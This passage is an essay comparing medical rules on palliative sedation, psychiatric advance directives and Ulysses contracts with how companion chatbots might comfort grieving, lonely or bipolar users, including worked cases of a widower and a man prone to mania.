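It is hard to know when other treatments have failed. Correa-Morales, Mantilla-Manoslava and Julià-Torras (2026), in *Reframing sedation for existential suffering*, imagine a doctor who prescribes a slow-acting drug for pain, finds the patient still in pain the next day, and declares the pain refractory. Most clinicians would find that unacceptable, but Correa-Morales and colleagues think clinicians often judge existential suffering refractory before treatment has had time to work. Moura (2026), a specialist nurse, writes in *Bridging theory-practice gaps in sedation for existential suffering* that nurses often see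 the benefits of treatment arrive late. Correa-Morales and colleagues say that in practice doctors sedate such patients as a bridge to slower treatments, and that no guideline recognises this, although the European provision for transient sedation seems to come close. They would prefer doctors to try fast-acting treatments such as ketamine or psilocybin first, though the evidence for those comes mostly from outside palliative care.

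Another worry is that a patient may be sedated for someone else's benefit. The clinicians interviewed for *Continuous palliative sedation until death* thought sedation could be justified either by the patient's own distress or by that of the family and staff who had to watch. Barry and colleagues warn that when the aims are unclear, staff may end up medicating a patient to relieve the people around him. They also point out that some patients value their suffering for religious reasons or fear that sedation would spoil what comes after death, which staff can learn only by asking.

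The European position seems better when the assessment is thorough. A flat ban protects some patients from hasty sedation but leaves a few others in torment, and planned waking gives the same protection with less harm. But in a hospital with no psychologist or chaplain, "nothing else helps" may only mean that nothing else is available. The AMA's rule would probably do more good there.

### How much of this fits a chatbot

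A chatbot shouldn't have to establish that someone's suffering is refractory before comforting them. The woman whose sister won't speak to her shouldn't need to show that seeing a friend and a doctor has failed before the chatbot says something kind. The rules for sedation are strict mainly because it can take away a patient's consciousness and ability to say stop, and a conversation takes away neither. Talking to the chatbot also doesn't usually prevent her from getting other help, such as ringing a friend the next day.

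The rule makes more sense when comfort numbs a worry that someone ought to act on, or replaces help that would work better. An app might distract a user every time he starts to fret about a lump in his neck, or he might find it so much easier to talk to than his therapist that he cancels his appointments. In such cases it is right to ask what a doctor would ask before sedating a patient: what else might help, how soon it would work, and what the user would lose by getting relief this way. The more the comfort numbs or displaces, the closer his distress should be to refractory before anyone provides it.

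The joint decision is much harder to copy. A user can tell a chatbot that her suffering is intolerable, but no professional is there to judge whether it is untreatable, and the operator earns more if she believes that nothing else would work. People in despair often say that nobody can help them. If a user says this, the chatbot should treat it as a description of how she feels, not as evidence about what help is available, and ask whom she has told.

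Monitoring is also harder for a chatbot, which has only a user's words and their timing, while a nurse can see a patient's face and hear his breathing. A user who stops replying may be asleep, calmer, or in danger, so a chatbot has reason to avoid strong interventions whose effects it can't observe.

Doctors who sedate a patient in his last days also needn't consider how it will affect him next year, whereas a chatbot's user usually goes on living. In the British trial, only repeated warm conversations raised people's wish for AI companionship. The timing of a chatbot's comfort therefore probably matters more than its depth, and the planned interruption of sedation may be the most useful practice to borrow.

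The rule on information applies fairly well to chatbots. A user can ask for the short version, and a chatbot needn't recite research findings to someone in tears. But the operator can't assume that a user who stays silent doesn't want to know.

### Loneliness as a signal

The AMA's council said that loneliness calls for company. Paul Bloom, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, makes a similar point about chatbots. In a July 2025 New Yorker essay, which his department summarises in *In the News* (Pereira, 2025), he calls loneliness "a little like a toothache of the soul". He says it hurts, but it also prompts people to text a friend, turn up for brunch and try harder with the people they already know.

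Bloom develops the argument in an interview with the neuroscientist David Eagleman, *Will AI cure loneliness?* (Eagleman, 2025). Hunger makes people look for food, and loneliness makes them look for other people and put some effort into keeping those relationships. Someone who could never feel lonely might be content to spend their whole life alone. Bloom worries even more about losing what people learn from each other. Boring people learn to tell better stories because listeners lose interest, and awkward teenagers learn to be considerate by making mistakes. They wouldn't get this feedback from a chatbot that responds to every joke as if it were hilarious.

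But Bloom makes an exception for people who have no alternative. If an eighty-year-old with dementia lived in an institution, had no visitors and enjoyed talking to a chatbot, Bloom thinks it would be monstrous to deny them the chatbot. In Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025), Bloom adds that the chatbot would keep talking for hours, however often the person repeated themselves. With Eagleman, Bloom compares this to opiates, which doctors give to people dying in pain but would never give to a seventeen-year-old with a sore back. This resembles the reasoning about refractory suffering, where strong relief is acceptable because milder remedies have failed.

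One reply is that loneliness is useful as a signal only if people can act on it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) notes that people who are lonely for a long time may come to distrust others and lose the motivation to seek them out. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a study of students who used a companion chatbot, 90% of whom were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations. Their loneliness seems to have led them to the chatbot. Easing this sort of loneliness a little might make it easier for people to approach others, especially if the chatbot encourages them to do so, as the Flourish app did.

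Today's chatbots may also not relieve loneliness enough to remove the signal. In the experiments on companion apps described earlier, a conversation lowered people's loneliness by a few points but left most of it in place. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also describes a controlled study in which using a chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Bloom's argument applies better to a companion good enough to make people stop wanting anyone else, and the newest models may be closer to that than the ones in these studies.

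Eagleman is more hopeful. A chatbot that told teenagers when a remark was hurtful could let them make mistakes before trying again with people. Bloom agrees that shy people would benefit from the practice, but asks what happens if they prefer the chatbot to people. That probably depends on the chatbot's design.

Bloom's exception for people with no alternative should also be applied with care. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) reports that heavy, emotionally dependent use of chatbots can displace human contact and worsen loneliness, particularly among people who already lack support from others. So the users who seem to have the best claim to a companion may also be at the greatest risk. These two points are compatible if we distinguish people who can't get company from people who don't have any at the moment. A seventy-year-old widower who knows nobody in his new town is in the second group.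 Calling his loneliness refractory would be premature, like giving up on a slow-acting drug after a day.

An institution can also move people from the second group into the first. If residents seem content with their tablets, a care home might stop recruiting volunteers to visit them, and then they really would have no alternative. Barry and colleagues' warning about relieving the carers applies here almost unchanged. The resident with dementia should have the chatbot, but the home should still keep looking for visitors.

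### A bereaved user who wants the subject avoided

A man's wife, Ruth, died three weeks ago. He talks to a companion app most evenings, and one night he writes: "Don't let me talk about Ruth. If I bring her up, change the subject. Every time."

He appears to have capacity, he knows what he is asking for, and nobody is pressing him. His grief fits what has happened to him, so the companion would have no reason to reduce it if he hadn't asked. The companion shouldn't make him prove first that his suffering is refractory. But he has asked for the conversational equivalent of continuous sedation, and there are milder versions.

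| Strength | What the companion does | When it seems acceptable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light | Never mentions Ruth first, but follows if he does | At once, for as long as he likes |
| Intermittent | Changes the subject at times he has picked, such as before work | At once, with a date for reviewing it |
| Continuous | Changes the subject whenever she comes up, and says that it is doing so | If the milder versions don't give him enough rest, and for a week or two at a time |
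| Continuous and hidden | Steers him away before he gets to her, without saying so | Almost never, because he can't tell when to object |

The companion could say, "I won't bring her up. If you do, I can change the subject on weekday evenings, when you have work the next day. Shall we try that until Sunday?" If he insists that it change the subject every time, it can agree to that until Sunday. It would be wrong to make him justify the request, because he is the judge of what he can bear.

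On Thursday he writes that he keeps hearing her cough in the next room. If the companion followed his instruction literally, it would ask about the garden, which would be a dreadful reply. It should say something like "You asked me to change the subject when Ruth came up. Shall I, or would you like to tell me about it?" He still has capacity, so his wishes on Thursday count for more than Monday's. The instruction also can't apply to everything that involves her death. The companion should help him with a letter from the bank about her account if he needs it, and if he says he wants to join her, it should turn to crisis help.

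He would learn more from a planned interruption than from being asked on Sunday whether he wants to carry on, since he may say yes out of habit. The companion would tell him that it will stop changing the subject for a day or two, and it wouldn't bring Ruth up itself during that time. He may talk about her and be glad he did. If he finds it unbearable, he can have the rule back at once.

The arrangement is more drastic if he has few other people to talk to. If his sister rings every evening and they talk about Ruth, an app that never mentions her gives him a break, much as a pub quiz would. If he hardly talks to anyone else, Ruth will be missing from nearly every conversation he has. The companion should therefore ask whether he talks to anyone about her. If he doesn't, it can still give him a rest, but it should keep the periods short and mention bereavement support, which the European framework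 expects staff to tell a dead patient's family about. Whether avoiding the subject for a fortnight helps or hinders grieving is an empirical question that can't be settled from the rules on sedation.

He might fairly object that nobody would ask him for a review date if he put the photograph albums in the attic, which is why the mildest version needs no date. But he would know where the albums were, whereas a skilful change of subject is easy to miss. People also adapt. By the summer he may want to talk about Ruth and have forgotten that he gave the instruction. If the companion still changed the subject when he mentioned her, he would probably conclude that it didn't want to hear about her.

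## Psychiatric advance directives, written while well

The widower gave his instruction about Ruth on a bad evening, with nobody's help, and by the summer he might have forgotten it. People with serious mental illness can make a similar arrangement more carefully. In a psychiatric advance directive, someone who is well writes down how they want to be treated in a later mental health crisis. Much of it concerns the writer's mood, since it covers which drugs staff may give, what calms the writer down and who should be called. This section covers ordinary directives, which have no clause telling staff to go ahead if the person later objects.

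### Writing one

In principle, anyone with decision-making capacity can write a psychiatric advance directive, but few people do so without help. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) reports a French trial in which half of the participants received a blank directive and the offer of a helper. Of these, 55% completed a directive, compared with 7% of the other participants, who received only information about directives.

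*Psychiatric Advance Directives and Artificial Intelligence* (Mouchabac et al., 2021) describes directives that patients write alone, directives that a trained carer helps to write, often through an interview, and directives that a patient and a staff member base on earlier crises. It also describes the joint crisis plan, which the patient negotiates with the care team while a third person runs the discussion. According to National Elf Service's *Joint crisis plans empowering service users with psychotic disorders*, this facilitator first meets the patient to go through what a plan might include, and at least a week later they meet with the psychiatrist to settle the text. A joint crisis plan takes more effort than filling in a form, but the psychiatrist reads the requests and can say which ones the service can't meet.

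Patients may also speak more freely to some helpers than to others. Tinland and colleagues used peer workers, who have been through mental distress and psychiatric care themselves and are trained and paid to support others. They argue that coercion affects the relationship between patients and professionals more than clinicians realise, so a professional helper may exert undue influence. A patient who hated being held down last time may find it easier to say so to someone who doesn't work on the ward. Earlier research they cite found that directives written with peer workers were more prescriptive than those written with clinicians, and that experts still rated them feasible.

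The French form asked for early signs of relapse, ways of coping, and preferences about treatment and support. A woman might write that her first signs are ringing old friends at midnight and giving away her clothes. She might agree to take the drug that worked last time but refuse the one that made her unable to sit still. A quiet room and the radio calm her, but a hand on her arm makes things worse. She wants staff to ring her brother, not her mother, and someone to feed the cat. Directives often contain this mixture. Researchers who analysed 221 joint crisis plans from an English trial found requests about the manner of care as well as about particular treatments.

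Many patients like the idea of a psychiatric advance directive but never write one. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* (Appel, 2024) cites a survey in Virginia in which more than 90% of patients, relatives, clinicians and others agreed that directives would give people more control over their lives. Appel thinks two fears explain much of the low uptake. Clinicians worry that patients will refuse all treatment, although the evidence suggests they don't, and most patients expect staff to ignore or overrule what they write. Time is another obstacle. In *Feasibility Testing And Preliminary Trial Of A Crisis Planning And Monitoring Intervention* (2025), 25 of 38 people offered help made some kind of crisis plan, but it took the helpers considerable time and persistence.

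### Finding it, and deciding that it applies

In the French trial, participants signed a paper directive and chose whether their psychiatrist or their health care agent (the person they had picked to speak for them) would keep it. Staff could also upload it to an electronic record if there was one. In a crisis, somebody had to mention that the directive existed. That might be the patient, who was probably in the worst position to do so.

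Many directives fail because staff don't consult them during a crisis. Nomura and Kanou (2026), in *Preference-based crisis care is an infrastructure problem*, cite a study in which staff consulted the directive in only about 20% of crises. When they did, the care matched it 67% of the time. So in roughly one crisis in eight, staff consulted the directive and the care matched it. Nomura and Kanou recommend keeping several copies, including one that the patient carries, because a copy held by one clinic is no use in another town's emergency department. *Integration of Psychiatric Advance Directives Into the Patient-Accessible Electronic Health Record* argues that helpers and staff training can't solve the access problem, and proposes digital directives instead.

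Someone must also decide that the directive applies. A woman who shows one of its early signs, such as ringing old friends at midnight, may still have capacity. While she does, she makes her own decisions, and the document is only a reminder of what she planned. The trigger for her written treatment choices is the clinicians' judgment that she can no longer make the decision in question. The directive can't specify in advance when she will lose capacity, even if it describes her early signs in detail.

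### When clinicians may depart from it

American states began passing laws on psychiatric directives in 1991. Appel shows that most of these laws make it easier to accept treatment in advance than to refuse it. In New Jersey, for example, clinicians need not follow a directive that would violate accepted standards of care, break the law or endanger anyone's life or health. A doctor who thinks the patient needs a drug can usually override a refusal by arguing that honoring it would violate accepted standards of care.

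The main challenge to such laws came from Nancy Hargrave, a woman diagnosed with schizophrenia who signed a document in 1999 refusing all psychiatric medication. In *Hargrave v. Vermont*, federal courts found that Vermont's power to override her document violated the Americans with Disabilities Act, the main federal law against disability discrimination. Some commentators feared that the ruling would discourage clinicians from using directives at all. Appel points out that Hargrave had in effect chosen long hospital stays over medication, a choice that was expensive for the state but didn't directly endanger her or anyone else. The ruling has not led to similar cases elsewhere in the country.

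England and Wales are moving towards somewhat stronger rules. The *Mental Health Act 2025* introduces the advance choice document, a written statement of someone's decisions, wishes or feelings about psychiatric admission or treatment if they later lack capacity. Health authorities will have to make arrangements to tell people about these documents and to help some of them write one, including through a conversation with a suitably qualified person. In doing so, they must consider the benefits of writing one within a year of leaving hospital. Clinicians will have to consider what the patient wrote, and NHS Providers says that they will have to give a reason for not following it. Having to give a reason may also make them more likely to read the document.

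A formal refusal of treatment (an advance decision) gets more protection. Under the *Mental Health Act 2025*, if a detained patient has validly refused a medication in advance, doctors may give it only for a "compelling reason". A reason is compelling only if no suitable alternative exists or the patient has refused all the alternatives too. An independent doctor must also certify the treatment, after consulting a nurse and one other professional who is neither a nurse nor a doctor. So a patient who refuses one treatment but names another she would accept is much better protected than one who refuses everything. These safeguards don't apply to some urgent treatment, including certain treatment to relieve serious suffering in a patient who lacks capacity.

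Most of this is not yet in force. By the summer of 2026 a few unrelated sections of the Act had taken effect, and Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* reported no timetable for the rest. In April a health minister told Parliament that the year's priority was updating the code of practice, according to Parallel Parliament's *Mental Health Act 2025* (2026). The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026) warns that the whole Act may take ten years to come into force.

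South London and Maudsley, a London hospital trust, has started helping patients write advance choice documents without waiting for the law. *Implementing Advance Choice Documents as Part of Routine Mental Health Care* (Namasaba, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the trust recruited senior professionals for this work. At the time of the report, patients had made 77 documents. Staff and patients found the process empowering, but staff complained of large caseloads, and patients doubted that anyone would find or honour the documents in a crisis.

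### Whether directives reduce coercion

The French trial has the most encouraging result. Tinland and colleagues recruited 394 adults in Lyon, Marseille and Paris with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder who had been hospitalized against their will in the past year. Over the next 12 months, 27.0% of the people offered a directive and a peer worker had at least one compulsory admission, compared with 39.9% of the control group. The number of people admitted for any reason hardly differed (70 and 79), so the offer seems to have changed how people entered hospital more than whether they did. Tinland and colleagues suggest that directives make people more willing to consider voluntary admission.

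It is less clear that the document itself made the difference. Only 29 people in the directive group used theirs during a crisis, and staff complied with it in 22 cases. Yet 26 fewer people in that group had a compulsory admission. Even if all 22 of those directives had prevented an admission, which is unlikely, they wouldn't explain the whole gap. Chance may have widened it, since the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 22 percentage points. Writing the directive probably also helped. Someone who has spent an afternoon with a peer worker going over her early signs may notice them sooner and ask for help. The trial can't separate the effect of the document from that of the peer worker's company.

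CRIMSON, an English trial of joint crisis plans, found almost no effect. Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 569 patients from 64 community mental health teams either to make a plan or to receive their usual care (*Clinical outcomes of Joint Crisis Plans to reduce compulsory treatment*). Later, 18% of those assigned to make a plan were admitted compulsorily, compared with 20% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Patients' relationships with their clinicians improved slightly, but no other outcome did.

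Staff often didn't carry out the intervention as planned. Almost half of the plans were made in routine review meetings because staff hadn't made time for separate ones, and Thornicroft and colleagues report that those meetings did not actively consider patients' preferences. Many patients couldn't remember the planning meeting as a separate event, and some said nobody followed their plan when a crisis came. In a smaller English trial, *Effect of joint crisis plans on use of compulsory treatment in psychiatry* (2004), a very similar plan had reduced compulsory treatment. *Advance decision-making in mental health* attributes the difference mainly to whether clinicians took the plans seriously. The facilitator in the 2004 trial was a senior nurse whom most of the teams already knew, while CRIMSON's facilitators were less senior and the teams didn't know them.

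Tinland and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Molyneaux and colleagues (2019), which pooled five European trials, including both English ones. People with crisis plans had a 25% lower risk of compulsory admission, with a plausible range of 7% to 39%. Without the one trial that had lost many of its participants, the estimated reduction fell to 22% and the range just included no effect. The meta-analysis found no reduction in admissions overall, which fits the French result. None of the plans in these trials was legally enforceable, so we can't tell from them what binding directives would do.

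Nomura and Kanou think that the disappointing results are weak evidence about directives. They argue that testing a plan without checking whether staff could find and read it is like testing a drug without making sure patients take it. This is a fair criticism of CRIMSON. But a busy service is limited to the staff it has, and if directives work only when a senior nurse supports each one, the CRIMSON result may better predict what most patients would get. The evidence supports offering directives with proper help, but gives little reason to expect much from handing out forms alone.

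### What AI could add

Mouchabac and colleagues propose using AI to suggest a template for the directive, keep it up to date and help a doctor decide whether the present crisis is the kind the patient had in mind. AI could also use phone data to detect changes such as unusual talkativeness, agitation or loss of social contact. The patient would choose which signs the system monitors and who hears about them, and could refuse AI altogether.

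They go further and suggest that AI could modify a directive "if necessary" and infer preferences that the patient has never stated. They warn that a doctor judging whether a patient can still express a preference might rely on the inferred one and wrongly reject what the patient is actually saying. They conclude that AI should only support decisions, and that a committee should audit such tools.

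The more routine uses of software look more valuable. It could prompt a patient who writes "no injections" to say whether that includes sedatives, flag a phone number that has changed, or show a nurse the right paragraph at four in the morning. But if software changes the document without asking the patient, the document no longer records the patient's consent.

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a stand-in for the patient. Fifteen adults aged 40 or over trained an AI agent to represent them in decisions about resuscitation, and considered five scenarios that ranged from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. Participants agreed with the agent 86.7% of the time. Research cited in the paper found that human proxies misjudge patients' wishes in about a third of cases, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because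 the participants were judging imaginary situations and could still speak for themselves. They imagined various roles for the agent, including a tool that helps people work out what they want and a proxy whose decisions a human approves.

Such an agent could stay as its owner trained it or change as she changes. Sim and colleagues favour one that adapts over time while respecting her values, and point out that people rarely revise their care plans and many don't know they can. But in psychiatry, an agent that learns from everything its owner writes would learn most from the weeks when she writes most, which for someone with bipolar disorder may be weeks of mania. It would then represent the state of mind the directive was meant to guard against. A sensible compromise would be for the agent to stop learning when early signs of illness appear, and at other times to suggest changes that take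 effect only if she approves them.

### Instructions for sleepless nights

Colin, a geography teacher, has bipolar disorder, with periods of depression and mania. When he is manic, he sleeps little, talks fast and feels capable of anything. Before his last two hospital admissions, he sat up most nights for a week talking to an AI assistant about his plan to open a school in Portugal. He is well now, and wants to tell the assistant how to speak to him if this happens again. His first draft is: "If I seem manic, calm me down, be supportive, and get help if it gets bad. Update this as needed."

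| What he must specify | How the first draft fails | A version that could work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signs | The assistant might mistake good news, or a week of late marking, for mania | "If I write after 1 a.m. two nights running, ask how long I slept. If it was under four hours both nights, tell me you're starting." |
| Permitted responses | "Calm me down" could cover anything from a breathing exercise to an hour of distraction | "Keep replies short and quiet. Suggest the radio or a bath once, then drop it." |
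| Unwanted responses | "Be supportive" could mean praising the school in Portugal | "Don't praise new plans or add to them. Offer to put them in a list for me to read after lunch." |
| Contacts | It doesn't name anyone or say what counts as bad | "On the third night, offer to text my sister Anne that I'm not sleeping. Send it only if I say yes, and show me the crisis team's number either way." |
| Expiry | The assistant could still be speaking to him this way in June | "Stop when I've slept six hours two nights in a row, or after five days. The whole directive lapses after six months." |
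| Review | In the middle of an episode he'd be sure that it needed updating | "I can switch this off whenever I like. I'll only rewrite it by day, with my nurse, and we'll look at it after every use." |

The hours and nights in the table should come from Colin's own history. His nurse and his sister can help, because people often don't remember how an episode began. Anne may recall that he started rearranging the kitchen a week before the late nights. With his permission, the assistant could also check what times he was writing in the weeks before each admission. Anne also needs to agree to her part and know what he would like her to do if she gets a text at three in the morning.

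The assistant asks Colin about sleep because it can see only what time he writes, and a man writing at two in the morning might be up with a crying baby. Even if software became good at detecting moods, asking would give Colin a chance to correct it. When the directive takes effect, the assistant should also tell him: "You asked me in March to keep things short after nights like these. Type 'usual' if you'd rather I didn't." Otherwise the quieter tone would be covert influence, even though he had asked for it.

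Suppose he types "usual" because he feels wonderful and wants to talk about Portugal. The assistant should go back to its normal tone, because his directive doesn't hold him to his earlier choice and a chatbot isn't qualified to decide that he has lost capacity. It doesn't have to be enthusiastic, though, and it can still mention that it is three in the morning and that his letter of resignation can wait until the afternoon. Crisis help still comes first if he talks about killing himself.

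The assistant can have Colin's instructions in front of it whenever he writes, whereas in a hospital he might depend on a stranger finding a sheet of paper. He can also rehearse with the assistant, which he couldn't do with a psychiatric ward. One afternoon he could pretend that it is the third bad night, type what he usually types then, and see whether the replies are what he wanted. He should repeat the rehearsal when the operator replaces the model, because the new one may follow the same words differently. He should also give his nurse a copy of the instructions and keep them consistent with any directive he has written for the hospital. Otherwise the assistant may suggest ringing someone he has told the ward not to call.

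After a real episode, he and his nurse can read the conversations and see what effect the instructions had. The short replies may have helped him sleep, or they may have annoyed him so much that he opened another chatbot, which didn't have the directive, and spent the night working out the school fees.

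## Ulysses contracts that override a later refusal

Colin could switch off his instructions by typing one word, and he was most likely to type it on the nights he had written them for. A Ulysses contract removes that option. The name comes from Homer's *Odyssey*, in which Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs to be released. The psychiatric form is the self-binding directive, in which a person who is well requests treatment in a later crisis even if they refuse it then.

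Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, describe a man who wants a Ulysses contract. P is a 48-year-old former electrician who has had about twenty hospital admissions. During one manic episode he lost everything in his flat, including the bed, and someone took his car. His family can tell when an episode is starting, but he usually refuses treatment at that point and seems too much in control for doctors to compel him. He says "they'll leave me on the street, to get worse and worse". He hates compulsory treatment, yet for three years he has been asking his doctors to use it sooner. He has listed the signs they should look for, including fast speech, irritability, "bible-bashing", going travelling and talking about philosophical questions.

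### The law in the Netherlands and elsewhere

The Netherlands has had legal rules on self-binding directives since 2008 and updated them in 2020. Gergel and Owen report that patients' organisations asked for the original rules so that patients could get compulsory treatment before they became an immediate risk.

*Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) describes the current version. Patients must be at least 16 and have capacity, which an independent physician assesses. They write the directive with the professional who treats them. It must describe the circumstances that call for compulsory treatment, what the treatment should be, how long it may last and when it must stop. A judge must still authorise the treatment, but decides whether the circumstances in the directive have arisen instead of whether the patient meets the usual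 test for compulsory care.

The procedure can take more than four weeks. According to Gergel and Owen, people who lose capacity during mania often regain it in about a month, so the judge's permission could arrive when the patient no longer needs it. *What is the Compulsory Mental Healthcare Act?*, a Dutch information page from Dwang in de zorg, describes an emergency procedure through the mayor. But compulsory care normally has to be the only way to prevent serious harm, and P wants treatment before that point.

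In *Choosing to limit choice*, Berghmans and van der Zanden (2012) warned that too much detail in the original rules on self-binding directives could work against patients. The new law hasn't clearly solved this. For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed Dutch patients and professionals, who thought the new law had both helped and hindered the use of directives. Many professionals still knew little about the directives.

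England and Wales have no law on self-binding, but Scholten and colleagues describe a partial substitute. Someone like P can write an advance statement that asks for an assessment under the Mental Health Act as soon as certain signs appear. Two doctors and a specialist social worker must still agree that he needs to be in hospital, though they can take his statement into account. German law makes advance directives binding, but a patient can't use one to set their own conditions for involuntary treatment.

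### Whether the person still has capacity

Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues (2023), in *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, reviewed 50 academic articles on these directives, the earliest from 1981. They found that writers often fail to say whose refusals a directive should override. A capacity-sensitive directive overrides a refusal only if the person has lost the capacity to decide about treatment. A capacity-insensitive directive also overrides a refusal made with that capacity, which is far more controversial because an adult with capacity can normally refuse treatment.

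Gergel and Owen propose a capacity-sensitive directive for people like P. When the signs he listed appear, his clinical team offers him the treatment he chose. If he refuses, the team immediately assesses his capacity, using his list as evidence. If he lacks capacity, the team detains and treats him in line with the directive, with the usual oversight by a tribunal or court. If he has capacity, he may refuse the treatment and cancel the directive. Gergel and Owen expect most people in a full manic episode to lack capacity, and cite a study in which 97% of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity.

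The original Dutch law has been criticised for leaving out the assessment. Under one Dutch directive, doctors could detain and treat a woman with bipolar disorder for six weeks if she showed any two of eight signs. The signs included unusual spending, and inviting people to dinner and buying presents, which many people also do when they are well.

Standing and Lawlor (2019), in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, defend binding people who still have capacity. They focus on what they call spiralling, when symptoms are returning but the person would still pass a capacity test. Treatment then may prevent a relapse, and a directive that takes effect only once capacity is lost will often come too late. They point out that Ulysses himself might pass the test while the Sirens are singing, since he could explain that everyone who has tried to reach them has died, and say that he accepts the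 risk and can't imagine a better death.

Two of the arguments for overriding a later refusal concern capacity. One is that competence comes in degrees, so a spiralling patient may be competent enough to pass a test but less competent than when she wrote the contract. We could then give more weight to her earlier decision, or require a higher level of competence to overrule it. The other argument defends temporary interference. If a man is about to cross a damaged bridge and may not know about the damage, we can stop him long enough to find out whether he knows. Doctors could likewise treat a patient who seems to be spiralling, and once she is stable she could change or cancel the contract.

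The two proposals differ less than they seem to. P asks for compulsory treatment "even if I seem to still have some control", which Gergel and Owen can't promise him. But assessors who use his list of signs would probably find sooner that he lacks capacity, which comes close to setting him a higher standard. The proposals still differ when he shows the signs but clearly has capacity. Gergel and Owen would then let him refuse treatment, whereas Standing and Lawlor would treat him unless he could show that he had really changed his mind.

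Their test for a real change of mind is sensible. A patient who makes an appointment to cancel his contract has probably changed his mind. He may well not have if he announces it only after he has stopped taking his medication, the police have picked him up and a psychiatrist is trying to treat him. They admit that doctors will sometimes get this wrong. For forced medication, the capacity-sensitive version seems safer, because having once signed something doesn't take away a right that everyone else keeps. The bridge argument works better for brief, mild interference than for weeks in hospital.

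### Whose choice should count

The usual justification for self-binding is precedent autonomy, the idea that a choice someone made while able to decide for themselves outranks a choice they make when they can't. This works well for P in the middle of a manic episode. It doesn't help when he has capacity both times, because then both choices are autonomous, and people ordinarily follow the later one.

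Some writers therefore appeal to authenticity, giving priority to the wishes that fit a person's lasting values. P and his family think he is himself when well and "a different person" when manic. Gergel and Owen argue that his true self is the one that stays recognisable over the years, and that mania interrupts it. Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth (2020), in *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, think this reasoning is circular. People's values change, and a destructive or impulsive wish can still be authentic. They suspect that we decide what would be good for someone and then call it what she really wants.

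That criticism seems right when we have only two conflicting wishes. In P's case we also know that, after some twenty admissions, he has repeatedly come back to the same view of what happened. Someone who has had one bad month has no such record, and Standing and Lawlor would accept contracts only from people who have relapsed before.

A deeper objection is that the man who signs the directive isn't the same man whom nurses will later hold down, so it's not obvious why he may consent on the other's behalf. Stephenson and colleagues found doubts about giving past wishes priority over present ones in 15 of the 50 articles. Gergel and Owen reply that P still knows he is P when he is manic, and remembers his life. The change is also temporary, and in a few months the man who signed will be back and have to live in the empty flat. This gives him a strong claim to a say in his treatment, though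 it doesn't make the forced injections any less real for the man who receives them.

Another objection uses John Stuart Mill's argument that nobody can validly sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would destroy the freedom that was supposed to justify it. This is a good reason not to allow permanent contracts, but a much weaker reason to reject contracts that have a time limit and that the patient can cancel when well.

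Autonomy is cited both for and against self-binding. Stephenson and colleagues found the claim that self-binding promotes autonomy in 38 articles and the claim that it diminishes autonomy in 26. They counted every reason an article mentioned, whether or not its author agreed, so the figures show how often each claim is discussed, not how many authors accept it. They explain the conflict by distinguishing two meanings of autonomy. Self-binding increases autonomy if the word means living by your long-term plans, but reduces it if the word means being able to do what you want at the moment. They suggest that anyone thinking of writing a directive should ask which of these matters more to them.

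Hallich (2024) argues in *Ulysses revisited* that a Ulysses contract justifies compulsory treatment and protects the doctor from blame, but that whether the treatment was right depends on whether the patient consents to it afterwards. A doctor who follows the contract can therefore be justified and still turn out to have done the wrong thing, while one who ignores it may turn out to have been right. Hallich concludes that such contracts should not be morally or legally binding.

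Some patients later wish that someone had intervened. In *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, Potthoff, Finke and colleagues (2022) interviewed people in Germany with personal or professional experience of bipolar disorder. One interviewee's colleagues had tried, during a manic episode, to have a guardian appointed who could commit the interviewee. The attempt failed, and the interviewee had often wished since then that it had succeeded. Another thought that compulsory treatment would feel different afterwards if they had asked for it: "I wanted to be tied up, so to speak".

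Retrospective consent is difficult to rely on because a doctor has to act before the patient's later opinion exists, and the treatment may affect that opinion, for better or worse. It is still useful for someone who has repeated episodes, because what P says after one is good evidence about how to handle the next. Hallich's view wouldn't oblige doctors to treat P early, but it would justify those who did, and at present even that justification is missing.

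### A case where binding may do harm

Lundahl and colleagues discuss patients with borderline personality disorder, which involves intense, rapidly changing emotions and often self-harm. In Stockholm, some of these patients arrive at an emergency unit and say they will accept admission only if it is compulsory, because they don't trust themselves to resist suicidal impulses if they are free to leave. They have decision-making capacity when they ask for this, but Swedish mental health law doesn't provide for it.

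It is hard for a doctor to turn down such a request, because if the patient goes home and dies, everyone will ask why. But Lundahl and colleagues argue that compulsion needs good evidence both that the patient lacks capacity and that she will benefit, and they find good evidence of neither. People with this disorder usually keep their capacity in a crisis, and nobody has shown that admission protects them from suicide. A patient also gets no practice at holding herself back if staff always do it for her, and English guidelines warn that taking over responsibility can undermine a patient's limited ability to look after herself.

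They limit this conclusion to borderline personality disorder and allow that self-binding may be acceptable in mania. They also concede that nobody knows whether a very short detention, say until the next morning, does the harm they fear. The case still shows that a sincere request for restraint from someone who understands her own problem isn't enough unless the restraint also helps.

### What people with bipolar disorder think

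*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest survey of patients' views. In late 2017 the charity Bipolar UK sent a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list, and 932 people with a diagnosis of bipolar disorder completed it and met the study's criteria. Of these, 77% thought self-binding was definitely or probably a good idea, 13% were neutral and 10% were against it.

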